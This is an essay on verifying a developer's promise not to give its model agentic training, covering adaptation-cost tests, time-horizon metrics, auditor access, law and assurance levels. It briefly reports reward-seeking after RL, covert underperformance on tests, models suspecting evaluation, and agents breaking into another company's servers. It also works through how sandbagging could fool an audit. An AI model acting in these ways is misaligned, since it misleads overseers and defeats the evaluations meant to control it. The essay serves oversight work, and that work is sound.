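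The experimental results conflict. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a test in which a model is taught, through made-up documents, that its grader prefers one thing and its users or developers another. They applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in an RL run, and the later versions followed the grader's preference more often. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect.

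Olmo 3 may have had too little RL, or the wrong kind, for the effect to appear. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that RL with automatic scoring doesn't always produce reward-seeking. Neither experiment compared reasoning RL with agentic RL, so an auditor still has no measurements showing that leaving out agentic training makes a model less likely to seek reward.

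### A cleaner comparison

A developer could answer much of the question about skill and persistence with checkpoints it probably already has. The chemists' company could take one checkpoint from just before its reasoning training and one from just after, if both have clean records. It could then fine-tune copies of each on sets of 100 to 5,000 agent trajectories, as Yang and colleagues did, and compare how many trajectories each needs to reach the same score. Because the two checkpoints would differ only in reasoning training, the comparison would avoid the problem with both Kimi-Dev and AliceAI.

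The trajectories should cover office work as well as chemistry, to show whether the benefit extends beyond the model's own subject. Counting correct first attempts separately from later recoveries would help distinguish skill from persistence. If the reasoning model needed only 100 office trajectories to match its predecessor's performance after 5,000, the regulator would have good reason to doubt that lighter rules were appropriate, even though the company had kept its promise. If both needed about the same number, the company could show that its reasoning training had not made the model much easier to turn into an office agent.

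## Testing what the finished model can do as an agent

The chemists' company may not have kept the checkpoints for that comparison, but the regulator can still test the finished model. A single attempt at an agent test would reveal little, because a model that has never used a command line may fail for trivial reasons, such as writing commands in the wrong format. Yang and colleagues note that when earlier teams trained agents from general pretrained models, the agents often misused their tools or repeated the same actions endlessly. The auditor should therefore test the model several times, with more help each time, and record how its score changes.

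### Four steps

The auditor starts with a simple scaffold consisting of a short instruction, a few tools, and a loop that returns each tool's result to the model. Every reference model gets the same scaffold. This step requires only API access, which lets the auditor send text to the model over a network and receive its replies. The tools can run on the auditor's own machines.

Next, the auditor tunes the scaffold to the model by trying other instructions, tool formats and ways of storing notes, and by adding two or three complete trajectories to the prompt as examples. The tuning has to use different tasks from the final test, or the prompts will be fitted to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, already works this way. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small set of tasks, then run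 the model six times on each task in a larger set. They also check whether the model cheated and whether it had enough tokens to finish. The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory take a day, but the process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

API access is still enough for this second step if the company lifts its usage limits, lets the auditor control the sampling settings and turns off any filter that blocks tool commands. Outside testers get roughly this access today. For example, before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) tested its capabilities through an API for 10 business days, using five tasks.

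In the third step, the auditor fine-tunes copies of the model on a fixed collection of trajectories. An auditor could reuse the published design of Yang and colleagues, who shuffled their 5,016 trajectories once and took sets of 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000, each containing all the smaller ones. A fresh copy of the model is trained on each set, and one more copy gets a single update. For this, the auditor needs either the weights or a service through which the company trains the copies on the auditor's data. With a service, the auditor could confirm that the company did the training by adding a few invented facts to the data and checking that each copy has learned them.

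This step takes little compute. The six sets in the Kimi-Dev experiment total about 690 million tokens. At the chip speed assumed earlier, training a model with 200 billion parameters on all of them would take less than 600 chip-hours.

The last step is a short RL run in environments that the auditor controls. Fine-tuning teaches a model to copy another agent's way of working, which may not suit it, whereas RL strengthens whatever works for the model. The auditor needs the weights, training software and many sandboxes. Twenty updates with 512 attempts each would take about 1,000 chip-hours, if each attempt uses as much compute as in the earlier estimate for a model of this size. A model that never succeeds earns no rewards to learn from, so it makes sense to start from a copy that has already learned from a few hundred trajectories. Even then, a failed run is weak evidence of inability. Yang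 and colleagues report that RL on attempts longer than a few dozen steps has often become unstable.

The third and fourth steps produce a strong chemistry model with practice acting as an agent, which the commitment was supposed to prevent. The auditor should keep the copies made in these steps on secure machines and delete them afterwards.

### Adaptation cost as a measurement

If S(D) is the model's score after training on D tokens of agent examples, the adaptation cost for a target score s is

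A(s) = the smallest D for which S(D) ≥ s.

The auditor could also state it in trajectories, chip-hours or dollars. Suppose an audit of the chemists' model produced these scores on a set of office tasks:

| Help or added training | Chemists' model | Reasoning model with clean records | Known agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scaffold | 6% | 3% | 41% |
| Tuned scaffold with examples | 19% | 8% | 46% |
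| 100 trajectories | 38% | 13% | 46% |
| 500 trajectories | 42% | 22% | 48% |
| 5,000 trajectories | 45% | 37% | 49% |
| 500 trajectories, then short RL | 47% | 31% | 52% |

The full curve shows that the chemists' model starts out incompetent as an agent but needs only about 100 trajectories to reach a score that the clean reference model reaches with 5,000. A regulator deciding whether a customer could "easily" turn the model into an agent needs that figure. An auditor who reported only the first row would leave it out and conclude that the model is no more of an agent than the clean one, while one who reported only the scores after 5,000 trajectories would conclude that it is almost as good as the known agent.

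The curve doesn't show why the model improves so quickly. The company may have secretly trained it on trajectories with a different set of tools, in which case the first hundred examples only taught it a new format. Or its reasoning training may have made it quick to learn. The copy that received a single update may help separate these explanations, because one update contains too little text to teach much. If that copy's score jumps, the model probably already had the skill, although some of it could still have come from reasoning training.

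The auditor should also expect irregular curves. One of the four checkpoints that Yang and colleagues tested did markedly worse with 200 trajectories than its neighbours on the curve would suggest, perhaps because it had memorised a narrow set of examples. Repeating each size with different random sets would show whether a dip like this is an accident. Chance matters too. On 500 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 40% has a standard error of

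√(0.4 × 0.6 / 500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points,

so its score will often be off by 2 points and occasionally by 4. With 100 tasks the standard error is 4.9 points, and the gap between 6% and 3% in the first row could easily be luck.

The number of attempts has a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues' final agent solved 48.6% of its issues with one attempt at each and 74.0% at least once in ten attempts. A report has to state whether its score counts a single attempt or any success in several.

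### Time horizons

The best-known measure of agentic ability is METR's time horizon. METR first estimates how long a human expert takes on each task, usually by paying people to do it. It then runs the model on the tasks and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)ᵏ),

where t is the human time, k describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and H is the 50% time horizon. A task that takes people exactly H has t/H = 1, so the predicted chance of success is one half. METR also publishes an 80% horizon. If k were 1, it would be a quarter of H.

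The length of the tasks that models can finish, measured by how long they take a person, has risen fast. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. METR's latest measurements, published in November 2026, are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

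The longest time horizons are also the least certain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) introduced a set of 228 tasks in January, but only 5 of its 31 long tasks had measured human times, and the newest models failed few of the tasks in the set. METR later warned that estimates above 16 hours from that set were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of the human times are estimates.

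None of this would matter much to an auditor if the chemists' model had a time horizon of a few minutes, but a different problem arises there. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a little fine-tuning took the chemists' model from 3 minutes to 30, the tenfold increase would overstate how much the model had improved.

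The human times may be wrong. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all models alike matters little when the auditor compares the chemists' model with others on the same tasks, but it would matter much more under a rule that set a limit on the horizon in hours.

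A time horizon also doesn't measure how long a model can act. METR notes that agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person, partly because they often write code in one go where a person would work in stages. A model with no practice at long tasks could therefore complete a programming task that takes a person two hours in three or four actions. The number of actions in each success is worth recording alongside the horizon, because the commitment concerns practice at acting over many steps.

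### Software, service and terminal tests

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 GitHub issues from the Kimi-Dev experiment, has the advantage that many developers have published scores on it. But it covers only software repair, and because the issues and their fixes are public, a model may have seen the answers in training. The score also means little unless the auditor holds the scaffold constant, because the percentage alone does not show whether an agent produced it. In its non-agentic pipeline, Kimi-Dev solved 48.0% of the issues with one candidate fix and one test per issue, and 60.4% with 40 of each. The agent made from Kimi-Dev solved 48.6%.

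Tau2 tests customer service by having the model talk to a simulated customer, follow a company's rules and change records in a database. This suits the chemists' case better in one respect, because success depends less on programming, which a reasoning model may have learned without acting. But the conversations are short compared with a day's work, and the result depends partly on how the simulated customer behaves.

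Terminal tests give the model a command line and a job, such as installing software or repairing a broken server, and then check the state of the machine. They come closest to the environments that developers buy for RL, but they leave out graphical programs and other people. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* lists Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a version for science among the model's tests. It also reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen, at roughly 40 minutes per task. A reference model's score on an older version of a test isn't comparable with a score on the newer one.

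All these tests use tasks that a program can score, and models do worse when success is harder to check. In one of METR's new tasks, models had to design evaluations for METR's own use, and staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal adds that Opus 5.5 came close on this task, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below the standard. Epoch AI gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

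*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam was criticising extrapolations rather than METR's direct measurements, and the companies' tasks were messier than METR's. Still, a regulator should not assume that a model with a one-day horizon can replace an employee for a day.

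This bias towards checkable tasks is less of a drawback when the aim is to find hidden training. A developer who secretly used RL would most likely have trained on automatically scored tasks too, so the tests cover the kind of skill that the training would have produced. The tests would be worse at detecting a model that had learned to act mainly by imitating office workers.

None of these scores measures whether a model pursues goals of its own. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that could lead people to lose control of an AI system. One property was agency, which the review divided into autonomy, complexity of goals and generality. Three of the reviewers independently rated whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole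 property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment.

Uuk and colleagues rated agency only "weakly plausible" because the evidence came from narrow experimental settings, few studies, or both. No study of any property scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use. The rating reflects the strength of the evidence, so it doesn't mean that agency is unlikely. They covered only systems available up to mid-2025, and today's models are far more capable. But even if newer models score higher on the same kind of test, the objection still applies, because it concerns what the tests measure.

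### Choosing reference models

To interpret a score of 38%, the auditor has to compare it with scores from models whose training is known, preferably some with agentic training and some without. A natural first requirement is that these models be similar in size to the audited model, since larger models tend to do better at everything.

Size alone is a poor guide to how well a model performs as an agent. Yang and colleagues list seven open models with fewer than 100 billion parameters that had been tested as agents on SWE-bench Verified by 2025. Their scores ranged from 37.2% to 60.7%, and the smallest model, with 20 billion parameters, scored highest. Some teams used their own scaffolds, which may account for part of the spread. The auditor should therefore rerun every reference model in the same scaffold and match the models on reasoning ability and date. A 2026 model may perform better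 as an agent than a 2024 model of the same size just because its web text contains more agent logs.

Clean reference models will be hard to find because developers rarely publish complete training records and nearly all the strongest models have had agentic training. The best substitutes may be the company's own earlier checkpoints, if an auditor has verified the records up to that point, or a few reasoning models that a public body trains for the purpose. Training one near the frontier would be expensive, so a regulator might have to use smaller models and extrapolate from the results.

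### From a score to a probability

Suppose the regulator thinks, before testing, that there is a 10% chance the company broke its promise. Suppose also that 90% of models with hidden agentic training would score high on the test, as would 40% of reasoning models without it. These figures are invented, but 40% is a reasonable guess if reasoning training carries over to acting as an agent.

Among 1,000 such models, 100 would be violators, of which 90 would score high. Of the 900 honest models, 360 would score high as well. A high score would therefore come from a violator 90 times out of 450, or 20% of the time. In general,

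P(violation | high score) = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b],

where p is the chance before the test, a is the share of violators that score high and b is the share of honest models that do. A low score would come from 10 violators and 540 honest models, so it reduces the chance of a violation to 10/550, or about 2%.

The high score has doubled the regulator's suspicion, but four out of five models with that score still come from honest companies. Accusing the company on this basis would be reckless, though going back to the records would be sensible. If the auditor had already found an unexplained jump between checkpoints there, and this had raised the chance of a violation to 30%, the same high score would raise it to 49%.

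The figure of 40% has to come from reference models, and there may be very few. If 4 out of 10 honest models scored high, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 12% and 74% (a 95% confidence interval). If 40 out of 100 did, it would lie between about 30% and 50%. The answer changes accordingly:

| Honest models that score high | Chance of violation after a high score | After a low score |
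|---|---|---|
| 12% | 45% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 40% | 20% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 17% | 2.2% |
| 74% | 12% | 4.1% |

With ten reference models, a high score could therefore leave the probability of a violation almost unchanged, raise it to nearly even odds, or put it anywhere in between. After a low score, the probability stays small in every case, provided that violators score high 90% of the time.

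More reference models will not help if the auditor is wrong about how they were trained. Suppose a fifth of the supposedly honest models had received agentic training, and 90% of those scored high. The observed 40% rate of high scores would then mean that only 27.5% of the truly honest models scored high. The chance of a violation after a high score would be 27% rather than 20%, so an auditor who trusted the reference group would be too lenient.

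The auditor can make the test more informative by using the whole curve. Honest reasoning models and violators may have similar scores after 5,000 trajectories but differ more after a single update. They are best compared at the point where the ratio of a to b is furthest from 1. The auditor must choose this point using the reference models before testing the company's model, because choosing it afterwards would make it possible to find a suspicious result on almost any curve.

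### Why a low score reassures less than it seems to

The 2% figure depends on the model doing its best. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that a model can perform below its ability without saying so. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that models can suspect they are being tested.

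A violator that deliberately underperformed on the test would look like an honest model with little skill. Suppose half of the violators that would otherwise score high underperformed in this way. Out of 1,000 models, 55 violators would then score low instead of 10, along with the same 540 honest models. The chance of a violation after a low score would be 55/595, or 9.2%, barely below the regulator's initial estimate of 10%. A high score would still be hard to fake, because a model can't complete tasks beyond its ability except by cheating on the test.

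### Tests, records and danger

The commitment concerns how a model acquired its abilities, which even a perfect test of those abilities could not show. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* treats assessing a system and verifying claims about its development as separate capacities, each with its own unsolved problems. METR makes a similar distinction in practice, stating that its work on Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

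Testers also rely on what developers tell them. When METR assessed GPT-5, OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A test that depends on the developer's information to be credible can hardly replace that information.

The opposing argument is that a model can cause harm as an agent only through what it is able and inclined to do, so its training history matters only as a clue to those things. A regulator who insisted on clean records might approve a model that any customer could turn into a skilled agent with a few chip-hours of compute, and penalise a company whose model was a poor agent but had been trained on some stray trajectories. On this view, the commitment is at best a substitute for the results rule that the regulator wants.

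This seems right about the purpose of the rules but too optimistic about the tests. A model may fail a test only because the testers didn't draw out its full ability, and the tests measure ability much better than inclination. A clean training record rules out one source of inclination, if Bengio and others are right that training a model on goals in an environment is dangerous in itself, though it doesn't measure inclination either.

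A high score or a low adaptation cost can therefore be enough to end the lighter rules for the chemists' company, even if its records are perfect, because those rules depend on the model being a poor agent. Neither result can show that the company lied. If the model scores low, the company should still not get the lighter rules unless its records are also clean.

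## Who audits, with what access, and how the finding is reported

The regulator needs an auditor to inspect the company's records and test its model. The auditor has to understand frontier training, have access to material the company regards as secret, and have nothing to gain from a favourable finding. Organisations that do well on one of these requirements tend to fall short on another.

### Four possible auditors

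A regulator doesn't depend on the company for money and can back its requests with fines, but it is usually short of staff. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

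A state institute such as the UK AI Security Institute has more experience testing frontier models. However, its access has depended largely on developers' cooperation, and a government that hopes to attract AI companies may not want its institute to embarrass one.

Private evaluators such as METR have the skill too, but they see only what their contracts allow, and the company they audit often pays them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that a lead auditor should hold no shares in the company and that the fee should not depend on the result. They concede that these rules are not enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable finding to bring more work. In other industries, a client that supplies more than 10 or 15% of a firm's fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence. An auditor of frontier developers has so few possible clients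 that it could hardly stay below that limit.

An internal audit office has the best access. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe an office that reports directly to the board and, by design, has unrestricted access to internal information. It could watch a training run as it happens. But its staff work for the company, and Brundage and colleagues do not consider it independent enough to give credible assurance on its own. Gomez and colleagues also discuss having an internal head of audit work with outside specialists.

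Splitting the audit of the commitment between an internal office and outside specialists seems best, provided the regulator chooses and pays the specialists. The internal office would keep the inventory and seal the logs during training, when outsiders are least likely to be present. The specialists would then test those records.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can already appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. It must take into account any contract an expert has had with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. The most experienced evaluators will often have such contracts, so the Commission may have to choose between skill and independence.

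### What the auditor needs to see

Each step of the audit needs different access:

| Step | Documents and data | Code | Environments | Weights | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the promise | Product claims, training plan | None | Examples of hard cases | None | Whoever drafted the promise |
| Inspecting environments | Inventory, invoices, stored attempts | Repositories with their history | All of them, with training settings and scaffold | None | The engineers who built them |
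| Searching training data | The full data, sampling weights, prompts for synthetic data | Filters and data scripts | None | None | Data staff and vendors |
| Checking the records | Sealed logs and hashes | The training program | Scoring programs for sampled updates | Saved checkpoints and training states | The engineers who ran the training |
| Accounting for compute | Chip-hours, job and power records | Job settings | None | None | Data-centre staff |
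| Testing the model | Notes on tool formats | None | The auditor's own | Final weights or a fine-tuning service | A technical contact |

Gomez and colleagues sort the information an internal auditor might use into four kinds: structural (such as organisation charts), procedural (such as internal reports), operational (such as interviews) and technical (such as code and logs). Technical information gives the best evidence but creates the greatest security risk. Nearly every step in the table depends on technical information, so an audit limited to policies and organisation charts could not check the commitment.

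### Protecting the company's secrets

The company has good reasons to be nervous about giving auditors access. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies, and an auditor who works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another. Export controls may also restrict which foreign nationals can see some of the material.

The simplest way to protect the code and trajectories is to have the auditor examine them in a reading room on the company's premises, using a monitored computer, and take away conclusions but no copies. Companies use a similar arrangement, called a "clean room", when they examine each other's books before a merger. Only a "clean team" may enter, and its members take no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest.

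In a reading room, the company can see which files the auditor opens. This does little harm once the company has sealed its records, but it could help managers prepare staff for interviews. The EU regulation lets the Commission protect its evaluation of a model by requiring the developer to turn off logging of the Commission's access.

The company could also divide the material among several auditors so that nobody sees everything. But at least one person would need to see the environments together with their settings and stored attempts. In the example inventory, for instance, the name "Code reasoning B" was not enough to identify the environment as agentic.

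Secure computing could reduce how much people have to read. The auditor writes a program that counts how often the model received a result and then acted again, and the company checks that the program can't leak anything else. The program runs on the company's files in an isolated area of a processor and releases only the counts and each file's hash. The auditor compares these hashes with the ones the company sealed earlier. People then need to visit the reading room only for the attempts that the program flags. Replaying updates this way would be harder, because it takes a cluster that both sides trust. The pilot by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute has so far covered only small systems that are not in commercial use.

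### What the law allows now

The European Union has the broadest powers. Its AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the technical documents that developers must keep, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance with the Act. Under Annex XI, those documents must describe the training methods, the type and origin of the data, the amount of compute and what the developer designed the model to optimise for. Developers of models with systemic risk must also describe their fine-tuning. Annex XI does not require an inventory of reinforcement-learning environments, but the Commission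 could probably request one as additional information if it needed one to assess compliance.

If the documents are insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The July regulation lists the kinds of access the Office may request, including source code, weights, hosting infrastructure and everything the developer's own employees can reach. Training environments are not on this list either. The wording leaves room for the Commission to argue that they are covered because employees can reach them, and for a developer to reply that the power covers access to a model but not to its training environments.

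A developer that obstructs the Commission can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Act does not forbid agentic training, so breaking a commitment to avoid it would not in itself violate the Act. The Commission would have a clearer case if the developer had supplied false information about its training.

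American state laws reach less far. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as all centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. None of these duties requires a developer to open its training environments to an auditor.

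New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A secret training run on office tasks would not be a reportable incident unless it led to something like a loss of control that injured someone.

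The chemists' model was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the thresholds in the New York and California laws but above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

California has also begun to regulate auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". Both laws define such an audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, so an audit of a voluntary promise might not qualify.

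A regulator that wants to see the environments therefore can't rely on existing law. It could instead offer the company the lighter rules in exchange for access, and the company would be free to decline.

### Staff as witnesses

Compute records are very unlikely to reveal a secret fine-tuning run of a few chip-hours. But somebody had to collect the training examples, start the run and put the resulting weights into the product, and the people who did this may be the best remaining source of evidence.

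Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among the ways to verify agreements on AI. They consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, because they need no new technology. They are unsure how effective the programmes would be, which depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal those accomplices are.

A simple calculation shows why the number matters. If each of n people who know about a violation has a probability q of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is

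1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each person who knows about the training independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 92% with 50 people and 14% with three. A large programme of agentic reinforcement learning might involve 50 people, including those who build the environments. A small fine-tuning run might involve only three, and the company could choose them for their loyalty, so even 14% may be too optimistic. An engineer who gave the job to a coding agent might not need help from anyone else.

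Interviews can also miss a secret training run. Suppose 400 people work on the company's models and three know about the run. An auditor who interviews 40 at random has only a 27% chance of meeting one of the three, and that person may lie. Baker and colleagues say that interviews work only if accomplices cannot lie undetected. They say better lie detection could help but warn that governments or companies could abuse it.

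The auditor can improve the odds of detecting a violation by using access records to find everyone who could start a training job or replace the released weights, and interviewing each of them separately. Specific questions will probably reveal more than asking whether the company kept its promise. The auditor could ask, for example, who chose the final checkpoint, what the alternatives were and which scores the choice was based on, then compare the answers with each other and with the log.

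Staff also need somewhere to report what they know. The European Commission opened a whistleblower channel for the AI Act in November 2025, which employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use anonymously (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The channel is for suspected breaches of the Act, so an engineer who knew only that the company had broken a voluntary commitment might not be sure it applied. The regulator could remove that doubt by providing a channel for reporting breaches of the commitment.

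### When talking to an evaluator becomes a dispute

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the two sides gave different reasons. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

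The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident in which its agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

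It is unclear from the public accounts who is right. If OpenAI is right, a company can invite an evaluator and still have a legitimate reason to control what employees share. If the researchers are right, employees can lose their jobs for helping an evaluator their company invited. In either case, an engineer at the chemists' company might now hesitate to answer an auditor's question.

An audit agreement could reduce that risk by stating which staff may speak to the auditor, about what, and through which channel. It should let the auditor meet them without managers present, protect them from dismissal for speaking within those terms, and let an independent person decide disputes about what they disclosed.

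### How much assurance a finding gives

Accountants distinguish between two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, though not zero, and then state the conclusion positively ("in our opinion, the accounts are fair"). For limited assurance, they do less work and report only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the accounts were wrong.

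Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers. The higher levels allow more time and deeper access, and require the auditor to take less on trust:

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor sees of the training | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Mainly the company's own statements | Any undisclosed training run |
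| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs and data, compute records | Undisclosed runs, and problems outside the samples |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All data and weights, detailed logs, compute accounts | Runs below an agreed size, and very sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen |

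The cost figures are loose estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the first level achievable and expected the second to be feasible by mid-2026. They considered the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible at the time, but thought both might become possible during 2027 with enough investment.

This is discouraging for verifying the commitment, because only the fourth level is claimed to detect relatively small hidden runs. Even that level might miss a run of a few chip-hours on rented machines.

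The auditor can give a separate level of assurance for each claim. A full search of the declared environments could support reasonable assurance about what they contain, while the same audit gives only limited assurance that no other training took place. Reporting one level for the whole audit would either understate the assurance for the first claim or overstate it for the second.

### Three sample findings

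Brundage and colleagues recommend that a report state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning, and that auditors fix their questions and criteria before they see any results. If the chemists' records were complete and clean, the central passage might read:

> The auditor examined the released model's training from its random starting weights onwards, including every reinforcement-learning environment, all 4 million stored attempts, all mid-training and fine-tuning data, and 300 randomly chosen updates, which the auditor replayed. In the auditor's opinion, this recorded training contained no agentic tasks or examples. A random sample of 3,000 pretraining documents contained no agent logs, which suggests that their share is below the 0.1% that the commitment permits. Nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest training outside the records, but these checks could have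 missed a run of a few chip-hours. After fine-tuning on 100 trajectories, the model scored 14% on office tasks, compared with 13% for a reasoning model with clean records.

The auditor uses "in the auditor's opinion" to give reasonable assurance about the records and "nothing came to the auditor's attention" to give limited assurance about anything outside them. A press release saying that the company passed would hide this difference.

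The next finding is for a company with clean records and a model that acts well:

> In the auditor's opinion, the recorded reinforcement learning, mid-training and fine-tuning contained no agentic tasks or examples. But after fine-tuning on 100 trajectories, the model scored 38% on office tasks, against 13% for a reasoning model with clean records. The auditor then replayed another 300 updates and interviewed everyone who could have started a training job, and found no undisclosed training. The score may reflect the model's reasoning training or a violation that the audit missed. A customer with the weights could turn this model into a competent agent with little further training.

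This wording does not accuse the company of lying, and its last sentence is enough for the regulator to end the lighter rules.

Missing records call for a third kind of finding:

> The company could not supply the stored attempts for updates 2,101 to 2,400, which it says it lost in a storage failure. The weights changed more during those updates than during any other 300 consecutive updates. The auditor found no agentic training in the remaining records but gives no opinion on whether the company kept the commitment.

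Accountants call this a disclaimer of opinion. It is not a finding of guilt, but the company should not receive the lighter rules, because otherwise companies could easily pass by deleting records. The company could fix the problem by returning to its checkpoint from update 2,100 and repeating the later training with complete logs.

Refusing to hand over records that exist deserves a harsher response. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without adequate justification. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat a lack of cooperation as a violation in itself, so the regulator would not have to prove what the withheld files contained.

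The company should see a draft and be able to correct factual errors, but not negotiate the conclusion. In the EU, a developer facing a possible fine has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings. The regulator and the company's board should receive the full report, and the public should receive a version with secrets removed. The public version must still state what the audit could have missed.

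### When a new audit is due

A finding applies to one set of weights at one time. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each certificate list the conditions it depends on and expire automatically when any of them changes materially. They note that there is no consensus yet on how large a change in an AI system's capabilities should trigger a new review. The commitment allows a simpler test, because any further training changes the weights and therefore their hash.

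When a model's hash changes, the auditor may not have to repeat the whole audit. If the company trains the model for another 500 updates and seals the records, the auditor can examine only the training after the last audited checkpoint. If the company compresses the weights, the auditor can repeat the compression and compare the results. If the company sells a different checkpoint from the same run, the auditor must confirm that checkpoint's place in the chain and repeat the agent tests on it. A smaller model trained on the first model's answers needs its own audit because it has its own starting weights and training data.

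Releasing the weights to the public should trigger a review, even though it doesn't change their hash. Before the release, the company can refuse to let customers fine-tune the model, but afterwards anyone can train it on trajectories. The company can't reliably recall the copies, so the auditor should measure the adaptation cost again before the release, using the best methods then available. The auditor should also measure it again if the company offers customers a fine-tuning service, although the company can still shut that service down.

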